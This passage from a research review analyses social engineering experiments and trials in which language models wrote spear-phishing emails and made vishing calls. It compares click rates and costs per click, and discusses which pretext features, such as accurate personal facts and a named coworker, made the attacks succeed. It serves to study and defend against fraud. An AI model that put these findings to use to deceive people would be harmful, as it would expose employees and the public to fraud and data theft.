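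In the experiment described in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016), four students called 48 researchers at the University of Twente. Each caller said that the researcher's computer was sending out spam and offered to help fix it immediately by having the researcher download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. Of the 26 people in the control group, who had not been warned, 12 (46%) did what the caller asked. The experiment compared them with people who had been warned. Everyone heard the same script, so the results can't show which part of the story worked.

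The email experiment in *Spear phishing in organisations explained* varied the story only slightly. It asked 593 employees for personal information, and half of the emails had a personalised opening. Of the employees who received the general version, 19% gave the information, compared with 29% of those who received the personalised version. Employees from cultures with a stronger respect for hierarchy were more likely to answer.

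Larger telephone studies have varied more features of the call. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019) tested ten versions of a scam call on 3,000 people at a university, none of whom knew about the study. A false caller ID significantly increased the number who revealed their Social Security numbers. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson tried 27 scripts with different pretexts and ways of drawing out information, but on only 186 people, or about seven per script, which is too few to rank the scripts individually.

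In *A test of interventions for security threats from social engineering* (2008), Michael Workman had people fill in a questionnaire and then observed how they behaved in security situations. Trust, commitment, obedience to authority and people's assessment of the threat strongly predicted whether social engineering succeeded. His other paper of that year, *Wisecrackers*, tested in the field whether the factors behind successful marketing also explain successful phishing and pretexting. This work compares employees with each other and has no control group that received a different story, so it can suggest who is likely to comply, but not whether a better pretext would succeed more often.

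### The NIST Phish Scale

A company that tests its staff with fake phishing emails needs to know how hard each email was to spot, or it can't tell whether a fall in clicks means the staff have improved. In 2020 researchers at NIST published the Phish Scale for this purpose. It combines a count of visible warning signs, such as spelling mistakes or a sender's address that doesn't match the name, with a rating of premise alignment, which is how well the email's story fits the recipient's work.

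To score premise alignment, a rater gives the email up to 8 points on each of four questions:

- Does it imitate a real workplace process?
- Is it relevant to the recipient's job?
- Does it fit other things that are going on, inside or outside the workplace?
- Would the recipient worry about the consequences of not clicking?

The rater then subtracts up to 8 points if the recipients have had training or warnings about this kind of story. A total of 18 or more counts as high and 10 or less as low.

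Alex's email about the scheduling workspace might score 8, 8, 4 and 2, totaling 22. If Northbridge had warned everyone last week about fake workspace notices, the total would fall to 14. The same email sent to an accountant who never uses the workspace might score only 8. (These scores are illustrative.) Premise alignment therefore depends on the recipient as much as on the text. It doesn't depend on whether the email is genuine, so a real notice about the workspace would get the same score as a fraudulent one.

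The NIST researchers developed the scale on phishing exercises that their institute had already run, so its agreement with those click rates isn't an independent test. A later trial with about 12,500 employees at an American financial technology company provides better evidence. The click rate rose from 7% for emails rated easy on the scale to 15% for those rated hard. The scale as a whole seems to predict clicks, but the trial doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from premise alignment, because a hard email usually has both a better-fitting story and fewer mistakes.

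### Role, fit or telling

The quality of the writing seems to have mattered least. Jagatic and colleagues needed only one line of text, and their garbled version still worked on more than half of its recipients. A language model could hardly have made that line much more effective. The useful part was an accurate list of friendships, which ordinary software collected in 2005. However, none of these experiments compared a well-written pretext with a clumsy one. Good writing may matter more to an attacker who has no friend's name to use, or who has to explain an unusual request.

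The evidence on authority is mixed. Authority made no significant difference to whether people gave up their keys, but *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* found that employees were more likely to click on emails containing signs of authority. That study covered 62,000 employees, but they received only nine different emails. The emails with signs of authority may have differed from the others in many other ways, and adding recipients wouldn't correct for that.

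Authority may work mainly when the person claiming it would normally make the request. Dr Smith's claim to be a doctor explained his call because doctors order medicines, whereas a visitor's air of importance doesn't explain why he needs someone's office key. Jagatic and colleagues cite an exercise at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from a fictitious colonel. The same idea could account for this result, since a colonel might well write to cadets about grades. But the exercise had no control group, so just as many cadets may have followed the link without the colonel's rank, out of interest in their grades.

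Contextual fit has the best support. A friend's name, a personalised opening and a plausible caller ID all raised compliance in direct comparisons. But a friend's name adds trust as well as fit, so recipients in the Indiana experiment might have followed the link even if the message was unlike anything the friend usually sent. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because it never used a friend's name on a message that the friend was unlikely to write.

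These studies do not show that falsehood itself helps an attacker, because every pretext in them was false, including those in the control groups. In the Indiana study, some students received a message from an invented stranger and others received a forged message from a friend. The forged message was more successful, but it also contained more accurate information, namely the name of a real friend. To measure what falsehood adds, researchers would have to compare a false pretext with a true one that is equally relevant to the recipient.

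Presumably, few students would have given their password to a researcher who asked for it openly. But a person can lie about who is asking as easily as a language model can.

### How long a warning lasts

Before the key experiment, Bullée and colleagues warned half of the employees. Of those warned, 37.0% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others. In the telephone experiment, they gave some departments a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed reminder. Among people called one week later, 1 of the 11 who remembered the warning followed the caller's instructions (9%). Among those called after two weeks, 6 of 11 did (55%), slightly more than in the control group.

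Those percentages rest on very few people. The one-week result is significant by the published test, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a probability of about 0.06 that chance alone would produce a difference this large, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also counted people as warned only if they remembered the materials, so anyone who had received the leaflet and forgotten it went into the control group. People who remember a security leaflet may be more careful than others to begin with. Forgetting can't explain the two-week result, however, because everyone in that group said they remembered the warning.

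CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's summary for a British security research centre, gives somewhat different figures: 17% against 40% for the download and 37% against 59% for the keys. It too says that the warning stopped helping when more time passed before the attack. That would fit Levine's view that people gradually return to trusting others when nothing alarms them.

Evidence from larger groups is less clear. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (2019) describes an experiment with more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry. Information about phishing and a simulated attack each substantially reduced the share who gave away their password, and combining them worked no better than either alone. Koning and Bullée describe a 2020 meta-analysis of 19 studies with 23,146 participants. On average, training had a medium-sized effect that declined slightly over time, but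 about one in three interventions had no effect or made things worse. Active methods such as games did better than reading. At the financial technology company, training made no significant difference to clicks.

The studies differ too much in their training and timing to show how fast the protection from training fades. If it fades within weeks, an attacker who can repeat attempts with little effort can keep trying until the staff become less careful.

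### Why the rates differ so much

The table shows what each group of researchers counted as success. The figures are for people who received no warning or were in the control group of a test of warnings.

| Experiment | What counted as success | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Hofling and colleagues, in Simply Psychology | Starting to give an overdose | 95% of 22 |
| Rank and Jacobson, in Simply Psychology | Preparing an overdose | 11% of 18 |
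| Jagatic and colleagues, friend's name | Entering a valid password | 72% of 487 |
| Jagatic and colleagues, stranger's name | Entering a valid password | 16% of 94 |
| Bullée and colleagues, keys | Handing over an office key | 62.5% |
| Bullée and colleagues, telephone | Downloading and running a program | 46% of 26 |
| *Spear phishing in organisations explained*, personalised | Giving personal information | 29% |
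| *Spear phishing in organisations explained*, general | Giving personal information | 19% |

Part of the variation comes from what each study measures. In the Indiana experiment, more than 80% of recipients of a friend's message followed the link, but only 72% went on to enter a password, so a click rate would have made the attack look more successful. The difference could be much larger when the second step is alarming, such as a bank transfer.

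The setting also matters. A telephone caller can answer objections and expects an immediate reply, while an email can wait until the recipient has time to think or ask someone. Even the same person may respond differently on different days. *Phishing in the Wild* (2023) tested four emails on 153 employees of an American national laboratory who did not expect them, and found that distress at work helped predict who would fall for one. Employees' reported suspicion was also a predictor, but they reported it after the attack, when being fooled might have changed how they remembered it.

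These differences make it misleading to compare rates across studies. If 50% of recipients clicked a link in a model's email, that would not mean the model had outperformed callers who persuaded 46% of a control group to run a program. Comparisons within a single experiment are much safer, provided the researchers changed only one thing.

### The ethics of testing people without telling them

Telling people about a test in advance can change the result, but testing them without warning means deceiving them without their consent. The Indiana researchers obtained a waiver of consent from their university's ethics committee under US federal rules, and sent everyone an explanation afterwards. Of the 1,731 people involved, 30 complained to the campus support centre and 7 asked to be excluded. Most comments on the project's website were supportive, though some participants called the work unethical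 or illegal and wanted the university to dismiss the researchers.

Nobody who commented admitted being fooled. Many said they would never fall for such an email and were writing on behalf of friends who had. Jagatic and colleagues concluded that surveys of fraud victims probably miss many cases, which is a reason to run field experiments despite the objections to them.

The experiment also affected people who never received a fake message. The researchers had used 810 people's addresses as senders, and some of them believed a virus had infected their computers. The nurses in Hofling's study were at risk of a different harm, because each learned that she had been ready to give a patient twice the maximum dose. His team interviewed them within about half an hour of the call, but some were still distressed.

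Researchers have found ways to reduce the deception, but these make the studies somewhat less realistic. Harris and colleagues obtained consent by telling participants to expect a scam call within the next three months. A large share were deceived anyway, which suggests that much of the risk remains after a general warning, although people who agree to such a study may differ from those who don't. Francia and colleagues asked volunteers to rate messages they knew were fake, rather than send emails with real colleagues' names and projects into workplaces. That protects the volunteers and their employers, but it measures what people say they would do, which was a poor predictor of what people did in Hofling's study.

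Ethics committees also limit what researchers can take from people and how long they can deceive them. Hofling's observer stopped the nurses before anyone received the drug, and the Indiana researchers never kept a password. Most of these experiments consisted of a single email, call or visit. Field experiments therefore offer almost no evidence about long frauds, such as pretending to love someone for three months and then asking for their savings. A tireless conversational partner would have the greatest advantage in frauds of this kind.

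## Field experiments with phishing emails written by language models

Several research groups have repeated such field experiments with pretexts written by language models, emailing them to people at work or university and counting clicks. These trials can show whether a model writes as persuasively as a person and how well it uses facts about the recipient. Like the earlier experiments, they can't isolate the effect of falsehood.

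### Personalised emails to 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, describe the most informative of these trials, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They sent one email to each of 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. There were four kinds:

- The generic human-written email was a false password warning, adapted from one that the university had used in earlier phishing training.
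- The generic model-written email invited staff to a survey about internal communication. The researchers chose it from three drafts by GPT-4o.
- A senior researcher who specialised in phishing wrote the human spear phishing emails, spending five minutes reading about each person online and two minutes writing.
- Small open models wrote the other spear phishing emails. Software searched the web for each person's address, and the models condensed the first five results into a profile and wrote an email to match.

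The researcher and the models used the same invented senders, and their emails had similar themes, such as conference invitations and offers to collaborate. All the small models could run on a single graphics card. The university's privacy rules were one reason for using them, although ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small test with volunteers.

The search found some public information about 4,010 employees, and only they could receive spear phishing. The researchers randomly chose 100 of them for human-written spear phishing and 600 for generic emails, and sent model-written spear phishing to the remaining 3,310. The search found nothing about the other 3,731 employees, who each received one of the two generic emails at random.

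A week before the first email, all staff received a notice about the exercise, with training material and instructions to delete anything suspicious. This probably reduced clicks, though perhaps not equally for all four kinds of email, since such training teaches people to recognise false password warnings in particular. The researchers also set the spam filter to let their emails through. This may have made little difference, because the university's filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

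The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails.

| Kind of email | All recipients | Only recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, model-written | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) |
| Generic, human-written | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |
| Spear phishing, model-written | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Spear phishing, human-written | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |

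Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for model-written spear phishing, which is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails they sent. They calculated their other three rates from delivered emails, and on that basis this rate is 10.4%.

They conclude that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate. But this compares people who have public information with a group made up mostly of people who don't, and the two groups differ even when sent the same email. Staff with no public information clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails, and those with some clicked on 5.9%, perhaps because some of the people the search couldn't find had stopped using their accounts. Among people with public information, personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, a factor of about 1.8. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large (p ≈ 0.001). Compared with the model-written generic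 email alone, the increase is from 6.8% to 10.4%, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

The 24.2% rate for human-written emails comes from only 99 emails, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 34%. Even the low end is well above the model's 10.4%. The researcher and the models drew on the same public information, so the models evidently didn't make full use of it. There's no obvious reason a better model couldn't beat one person who spends seven minutes on each email, though Czybik and colleagues treat 24.2% as an upper bound for such models.

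### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three nearly equal groups by the length of the profile the model had written about them. The group with the longest profiles clicked least on personalised emails, although one would expect an attacker who knows more about a target to do better. The last column of the table combines the two generic emails.

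| Length of profile | Model-written spear phishing | Generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

Personalisation therefore more than doubled the click rate for people with short profiles but barely raised it for people with long ones. The researchers think the models kept less closely to the facts when they had more of them to work with. To test this, they first compared the words in each profile with the words in the web text it was based on, using a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). At the 60th percentile, the score was 0.40 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.20 for long ones.

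Czybik and colleagues then compared the profiles with the finished emails. The typical email reused 18% of the words in a short or medium profile and 17% in a long one. They also checked how closely the 15 most common words in the profile matched those in the email. The match was very poor for 65% of emails based on short profiles, 62% for medium profiles and 70% for long ones. They infer that models repeated the facts when given few of them, but rephrased them, generalised and changed the subject when given many.

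If they are right, inventing details freely makes a model worse at spear phishing. This fits the survey by Francia and colleagues, in which wrong details made people suspicious. Training a model to stick to its sources could then improve its attacks.

However, these measures only count shared words, so an accurate paraphrase scores lower than a false sentence built from the profile's own words. Scores also depend on length, because a short email can repeat most of a short profile but only a fraction of a long one, however accurate it is. The drop in clicks doesn't match the drop in overlap well either. Overlap between profile and source fell more from short to medium profiles than from medium to long ones, but clicks barely changed from short to medium and halved from medium to long.

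People with long profiles might simply be more careful. They clicked on the generic emails about as often as everyone else, which is some evidence against this. But 10 clicks from 183 emails are compatible with a true rate between 3% and 10%, so they could still be much more cautious than their colleagues.

They might also distrust this type of email. A professor with a long publication list probably receives many dubious conference invitations, and the spear phishing emails were often invitations of that kind. Such a person could ignore them and still fall for a password warning, which would produce the pattern in the table without any drift from the facts. The researchers couldn't compare professors with administrators because the staff council required clicks to be anonymous.

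Some profiles may also have been long because they mixed up several people. Czybik and colleagues noticed that the models occasionally blended people with similar names. An email could follow such a profile faithfully and still be wrong about the recipient, a problem that more careful research would solve.

Drift is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it will remain weak until researchers separate it from the other explanations. They could do this by randomly varying how much the model is told about similar people and having someone check every claim in the emails.

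### A small trial with a stronger model

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found no gap between model and human. They recruited 101 people, mostly through campus flyers and university email lists, and randomly assigned them to four groups. In the automated group, GPT-4o researched each participant and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the email. Another group received emails produced the same way, but two of the researchers could correct them first.

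| Kind of email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Control, adapted from spam | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Automated with human corrections | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The counts follow from the published percentages, although the article elsewhere gives 25 people in the automated group and 26 in the corrected group. With groups this small, equal rates are weak evidence that the methods work equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the automated emails runs from about 35% to 71%, so one method could easily be much better than another.

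The human experts also had a different task. They wrote one email offering places on a multidisciplinary research project and sent it to everyone in their group. The trial therefore compares a model's individually tailored emails with one well-chosen email by people, and can't show that the model matches an expert who researches each target. In 11 of the 24 copies of the human email, the link also mistakenly extended over the last 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who received the correct version. The numbers are too small to show that the mistake increased clicks, but they make the overall click rate of 54% an even less reliable measure of the experts' skill.

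An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, with 112 participants, gave a very different result. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024), 37% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4 and 74% on emails that experts wrote by hand using guidelines on persuasion. Better models can't fully explain the change from that trial to the later one, because the rate for human-written emails fell by 20 percentage points while the rate for model-written emails rose by 17. The participants or the emails must have differed in other ways, or the small samples produced part of the change by chance.

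The control email was a weak comparison. Heiding and colleagues made it by rewording real spam until email programs stopped blocking it. It offered a research workshop that required payment, while the experts' email offered a research collaboration. The offer, the quality of the writing and the degree of personalisation all differed, so the rise from 12% to 54% doesn't measure the effect of personalisation. The experts also reached 54% without researching anyone individually. An offer that suited students and researchers in general seems to have been enough for this audience, though it would probably fail with a more mixed one.

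In written comments, about 40% of participants in the two groups with model-written emails gave personalisation as a reason for trusting the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. The automated research found accurate and sufficient information in 88% of cases, found the right person but little useful information in 8%, and picked the wrong person in 4%. Participants had made this research easier by giving their university and field when they signed up.

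The click rate was almost the same with human corrections as without them. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails in the corrected group, usually by only a word or a few. A human writer seemed much more valuable when compared with the Braunschweig models, but Heiding and colleagues used a stronger writing model and had better information.

### Why 10% and 54% are not comparable

The two trials differed in nearly every respect, so their headline figures don't show that a better model makes spear phishing five times as effective.

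| | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Staff who had not volunteered | Volunteers, who received $5 or a donation |
| What they expected | A phishing exercise | Targeted marketing emails |
| Starting information | An email address | University and field of work |
| Model that wrote the emails | A small open model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Automated emails sent | 3,310 | 26 |

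Volunteers who have agreed to receive emails for a study have a good reason to open them, and some may have clicked because they guessed that a message came from the researchers. The Braunschweig staff had a reason not to click, because they had just received instructions to delete suspicious messages.

Comparing the human-written emails gives a rough idea of how much the setting matters. A researcher who tailored each message got 24% of the Braunschweig staff to click, while the experts in the other trial got 54% by sending everyone the same message. People wrote both sets of emails, so differences between models can't explain this gap. The audience and the offer probably explain much of the gap between the automated emails too.

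Dividing each rate by its control rate doesn't make the two trials comparable, because their control emails differed. In Braunschweig, automated spear phishing did 1.8 times as well among comparable staff as generic emails, which were a survey invitation and a password warning. In the smaller trial, it did 4.7 times as well as the control, which was adapted spam. Measuring how much the stronger model adds would require a trial that gave both models the same information about similar people.

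### The writer matters less than the story

Most phishing emails aren't individually tailored, so it also matters whether models write better generic ones. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 9,129 employees of a large American university, including student workers. It studied lateral phishing, in which an attacker writes from an account inside the organisation. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote one email for each of three stories: a supervisor asking for information about professional development, an event office taking reservations for eclipse glasses, and an unfamiliar colleague offering remote work.

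The model and the professional worked from the same instructions. The researchers then lightly edited the professional's emails to match the model's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation, but kept the professional's style. The experiment is therefore a fairly good comparison of two competent writers' styles. The percentages below are shares of all recipients.

| Story | Clicked, human-written | Clicked, model-written | Entered data, both writers |
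|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.9% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

The story in the email affected clicks far more than whether a professional or a language model wrote it. The supervisor's request drew more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, and the professional and the model performed almost equally on both. Only the eclipse emails showed a significant difference in clicks between the two. Without those emails, the overall click rates would be 13.1% for the professional and 13.0% for the model.

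The model's eclipse email was better than the professional's, but with only one email from each, a different draft from either might have reversed the result. Researchers would need many emails from each to learn how models and professionals compare in general. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun came closer to such a design in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), where each of 14,733 employees received eight different test emails over more than a year. They didn't compare models with people, but researchers can use their design to see how the same employees respond to different messages.

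Click rates also understate the advantage of a good story. About half of the people who clicked on the supervisor's email went on to enter data, compared with less than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer. Overall, recipients of the supervisor's email were about ten times as likely to enter data as recipients of the job offer. As in the Indiana experiment with friends' names, the effects of fit and trust are mixed together, because the supervisor's email combined a plausible request with a sender the recipient knew.

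Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire in which they rated influences on their trust from 1 to 5. The internal address averaged 4.77, the email's relevance to them 4.35, and urgency 3.43. Some respondents had talked about professional development with their supervisor earlier the same day. Bethany and colleagues couldn't have known about those conversations, so the generic email fitted these people by chance. An attacker who writes to thousands of people will often get such matches without knowing anything about the recipients.

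Two larger trials also tested emails without individual personalisation. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, studied 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes. Czybik and colleagues, in a review of earlier work, report that click rates in that trial exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and that model-written emails outperformed traditional ones in some cases. The same review covers a 2025 master's thesis by Nathan Sniegowski of Marquette University, with 23,743 recipients. He used models with extra training for the task and found that their emails often seemed more credible because they were relevant and polished. These results are consistent with the near tie in the university trial, since model-written emails should still do better in some comparisons if the writer matters little and individual emails vary a lot.

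Fluency therefore seems to make a model's phishing emails about as effective as a competent writer's, but not clearly more effective. None of these trials measured how much fluency helps poor writers, because none included a clumsy human email with the same story. There is stronger evidence that contextual fit helps, from the supervisor's email and the roughly 1.8-fold effect of personalisation in Braunschweig. The human researcher's 24% suggests that emails based on accurate information can work better than those the small models wrote.

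### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues produced 4,010 personalised emails for about $120, spending $20 of that on web searches and the rest on computing. That is $0.03 an email, or about $0.30 a click. Heiding and colleagues paid about $0.04 an email.

The Braunschweig researcher needed seven minutes per email. At $34.55 an hour, the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use, each email would cost about $4 and each click nearly $17. At $2.25 an hour, their estimate of the global average wage, each click would cost just over a dollar. The human-written emails were more than twice as effective as the model's, but clicks on the model's emails were cheaper at either wage. To get 330 clicks, the researcher would have needed about 1,360 emails and 159 hours of work.

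A generic email costs almost nothing per recipient, so attackers also have to decide whether personalisation is worth paying for. Among people about whom public information was available, personalising 100 delivered emails cost about $3 and produced 4.5 extra clicks, or 67 cents per extra click. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful attack earns $136 and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to one, which makes a click worth between $0.82 and $10.74. Personalisation is profitable under these assumptions, but the percentages come from ordinary online marketing, and nobody knows how well they apply to fraud.

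Their estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable also calls for caution. It counts 30 minutes of work for every email in the expert group, although the experts wrote one text for all 24 people. An attacker who reused a good email would have much lower costs.

The price per email also leaves out the cost of building the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at 260 hours of skilled work, worth $16,120. If the Braunschweig system cost as much, spreading that sum over 4,010 emails would add about $4 to each, which is what the human researcher's time per email costs at American wages. Over a million emails, it would add less than two cents to each. Automation is therefore much cheaper than writing by hand only if the attacker has a very large number of targets or runs many campaigns.

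## Simulated attacks on volunteers by email, phone and chat

Researchers stage attacks on volunteers to study why people click on emailed links and how they respond to an attacker in conversation. Email field trials record clicks but not the reasons for them, and they end before any conversation begins. In simulations, volunteers can explain what they thought of an email, guard made-up secrets or chat with a stranger for a week. These simulations are less realistic than field trials because volunteers have agreed to take part in a study and have little to lose.

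### Adding workplace details step by step

The example of Alex comes from the survey by Francia and colleagues, in which 180 working adults in the United States judged phishing emails written for them. Each participant entered facts about their job, including a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for that person, two at each of four levels of information. Participants knew every email was a simulated attack. They rated how convincing each was from 0 to 100 and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

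| Level | What the model knew | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Across all 1,436 ratings, each extra level added an estimated 2.40 points and raised the odds of saying "open the link" by 28%. Both effects are modest. Ratings at each level had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the whole rise from Level 1 to Level 4 is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A 28% increase in odds would raise a 32% chance of saying "open the link" to about 38%. The gain also wasn't steady, and only Level 4 produced clearly more stated clicks than Level 1.

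Level 4 added both the coworker and the project, so the table can't show which made the difference. In 300 of the 358 emails at this level, a named person wrote to the participant and mentioned the coworker. Participants said they would click on 47.3% of these, compared with 31.0% of emails from a department or organisation. Francia and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the coworker's name from that of the other details, because no email below Level 4 could mention the coworker.

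The published totals do allow a comparison within Level 4. Participants would have clicked on 142 of the 300 emails in which a named person mentioned the coworker (47%), but on only 12 of the other 58 (21%), a lower rate than at Level 1. The whole advantage of Level 4 therefore came from the emails in which a named person mentioned the coworker. However, the model chose the sender, and it may have used departments as senders for stories that people distrust anyway, such as security notices. It never posed as the coworker, so the survey didn't test the kind of forgery that worked so well on students in Indiana.

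More detail also seemed to make people less likely to report the email. Reports fell from about 25% of all responses at Level 1 to 16% at Level 4, partly because more people would have clicked and partly because more of the others would have just deleted the email. If employees behave this way at work, a security team would get fewer reports of the emails that fool the most people.

### What gave an email away

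Participants also explained what they found convincing and unconvincing about their highest-rated and lowest-rated emails. The researchers sorted 701 usable answers by theme and noted whether each mention counted for or against the email. The table leaves out 22 remarks that gave no specific reason.

| Theme | Mentions | Share in the email's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, favours and rewards | 95 | 76% |
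| Fit with the person's own work | 329 | 67% |
| Urgency or pressure | 82 | 52% |
| Tone and formatting | 326 | 47% |
| Sender | 145 | 42% |
| What the email asked for | 161 | 24% |
| Use of email for this purpose | 62 | 6% |

A third of the remarks about fit were complaints. One email told a participant who doesn't write lesson plans to bring some. Another mentioned an events coordination team that the recipient's workplace doesn't have. The researchers had told GPT-4o not to invent departments and to leave the department out if it was unsure, but it apparently invented one anyway. The emails were otherwise about as accurate as personalised emails can be, because the recipients had supplied the facts themselves. An attacker who has to find a target's coworkers and projects online will introduce more mistakes.

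Participants also said that a genuine request of this sort would have come through Microsoft Teams or by phone, not by email. A model can have information about someone's job title, tasks and colleagues but not about such habits. Good grammar alone doesn't give an email the right tone, because the tone also has to suit the workplace. A casual email seemed genuine to someone whose colleagues write casually, while stock greetings and flattery put people off.

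In Braunschweig, the staff the models had the most information about clicked least, whereas in this survey more information helped. Both results could be true if models write well from a few correct facts but badly from a long, muddled profile. The survey supports that explanation only indirectly, because nobody in it had a long profile.

### Phone calls to a make-believe office

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested a model in phone calls, where participants could ask it questions, unlike in email surveys. They connected GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to commercial speech software and had it call 240 volunteers. Each volunteer played a secretary at an invented company and had a page of company information on screen, some of it secret. Each received three calls, two of them harmless. In the other, the model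 posed as a business partner, a personnel officer or an IT specialist and tried to get the volunteer to reveal one secret.

The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the one before. Each percentage for a single secret in the table is based on 20 people.

| Instructions | Chief executive's number | Social Security number | Password | All |
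|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 90% | 70% | 70% | 77% |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 85% | 50% | 40% | 58% |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 40% | 40% | 35% | 38% |
| The same, with news of earlier phone attacks on the company | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% |

Overall, 124 people (52%) gave up the secret. The general warning made volunteers more careful with passwords but hardly affected how often they disclosed the chief executive's direct number. They disclosed the number less often only when the instructions listed direct phone numbers as an example of sensitive information. Without that example, many may not have realised that the number was secret. If so, part of the 52% reflects uncertainty about what to protect, and the caller's skill mattered little in those cases. The groups also took part one after another, so they may have differed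 in ways other than the warning they received.

Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 deflected the request rather than refusing outright or arguing, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking the caller to send an email. Like Alex calling a colleague back on a known number, this moves the request to a channel that the caller doesn't control.

The published version of the study, *Sounds Vishy* (2025), describes hallucinations as a threat to the realism of a call. The researchers tried to prevent them, but they still happened. When one volunteer asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, the model made up a name and a history of meetings with him. The volunteer had the real name on screen and ended the call. When volunteers asked the model for its email address and phone number, it made those up too, and they were much harder to check during the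 conversation. These are single examples, but they fit the earlier calculation, in which inventing details freely is safe only where nobody can check them.

Successful calls lasted 92 seconds on average and unsuccessful ones about 127. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer call gives people more chances to notice an attack. But resistance could equally be what makes a call longer, since the call ends sooner when someone hands over the password at once. The figures therefore don't count against the idea that a model's ability to keep talking without tiring helps its attacks succeed.

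An attack call cost about 39 cents, or between $0.50 and $1.16 per secret obtained, depending on the warning volunteers received. The main experiment showed that a model could extract secrets by phone cheaply in 2024. It had no human callers, so it did not show whether the model was better or worse at this than a person.

### Better voices

The voice was a weak point of the 2024 system. After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of volunteers said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges. They most often mentioned an unnatural voice or way of speaking, a lack of emotion, and delays. Some may have overestimated how early they noticed, but even if only half are right, many people gave secrets to a caller they suspected was a machine, perhaps because their instructions didn't require them to treat a machine differently.

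Synthetic voices have since become harder to recognise. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 openings of scam calls to 22 listeners. Human speakers recorded half, and software produced the other half from the same scripts. Listeners correctly judged whether a voice was human or synthetic only 37.5% of the time. Most took six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for synthetic. They listened for pauses, filler words, rhythm and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "ums" and pauses into both versions.

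The experiment used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so the result may depend heavily on those four voices. The human speakers read from a script, which can sound stilted. A clip of 10 to 15 seconds also contains none of the delays and interruptions that exposed the caller in 2024. The test shows that a good synthetic voice can pass for human in a short recording, which is easier than passing in a live call.

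*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 4,100 American adults listened to recordings or read transcripts of scam calls made with leading voice models or by people. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, and 36% did for calls that appeared to come from a relative in distress. The best synthetic voices were rated about as highly as human voices, and occasionally slightly higher.

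The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the participant found the caller. This explains less than it seems to, because someone inclined to comply will also describe the caller as persuasive. The difference between the callers' stories is more informative. A plea from a relative gives people a reason to act that a generic company message doesn't, whether the caller is a person or a machine.

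Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main risk today comes from cheap automation, although they don't rule out "superhuman" persuasion by future systems. They estimate that human callers paid American wages would lose money, while several of the AI systems could make a profit. This supports their conclusion about cheap automation, but the estimate depends on how many of the people who say they might comply would actually do so.

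### A week of texting

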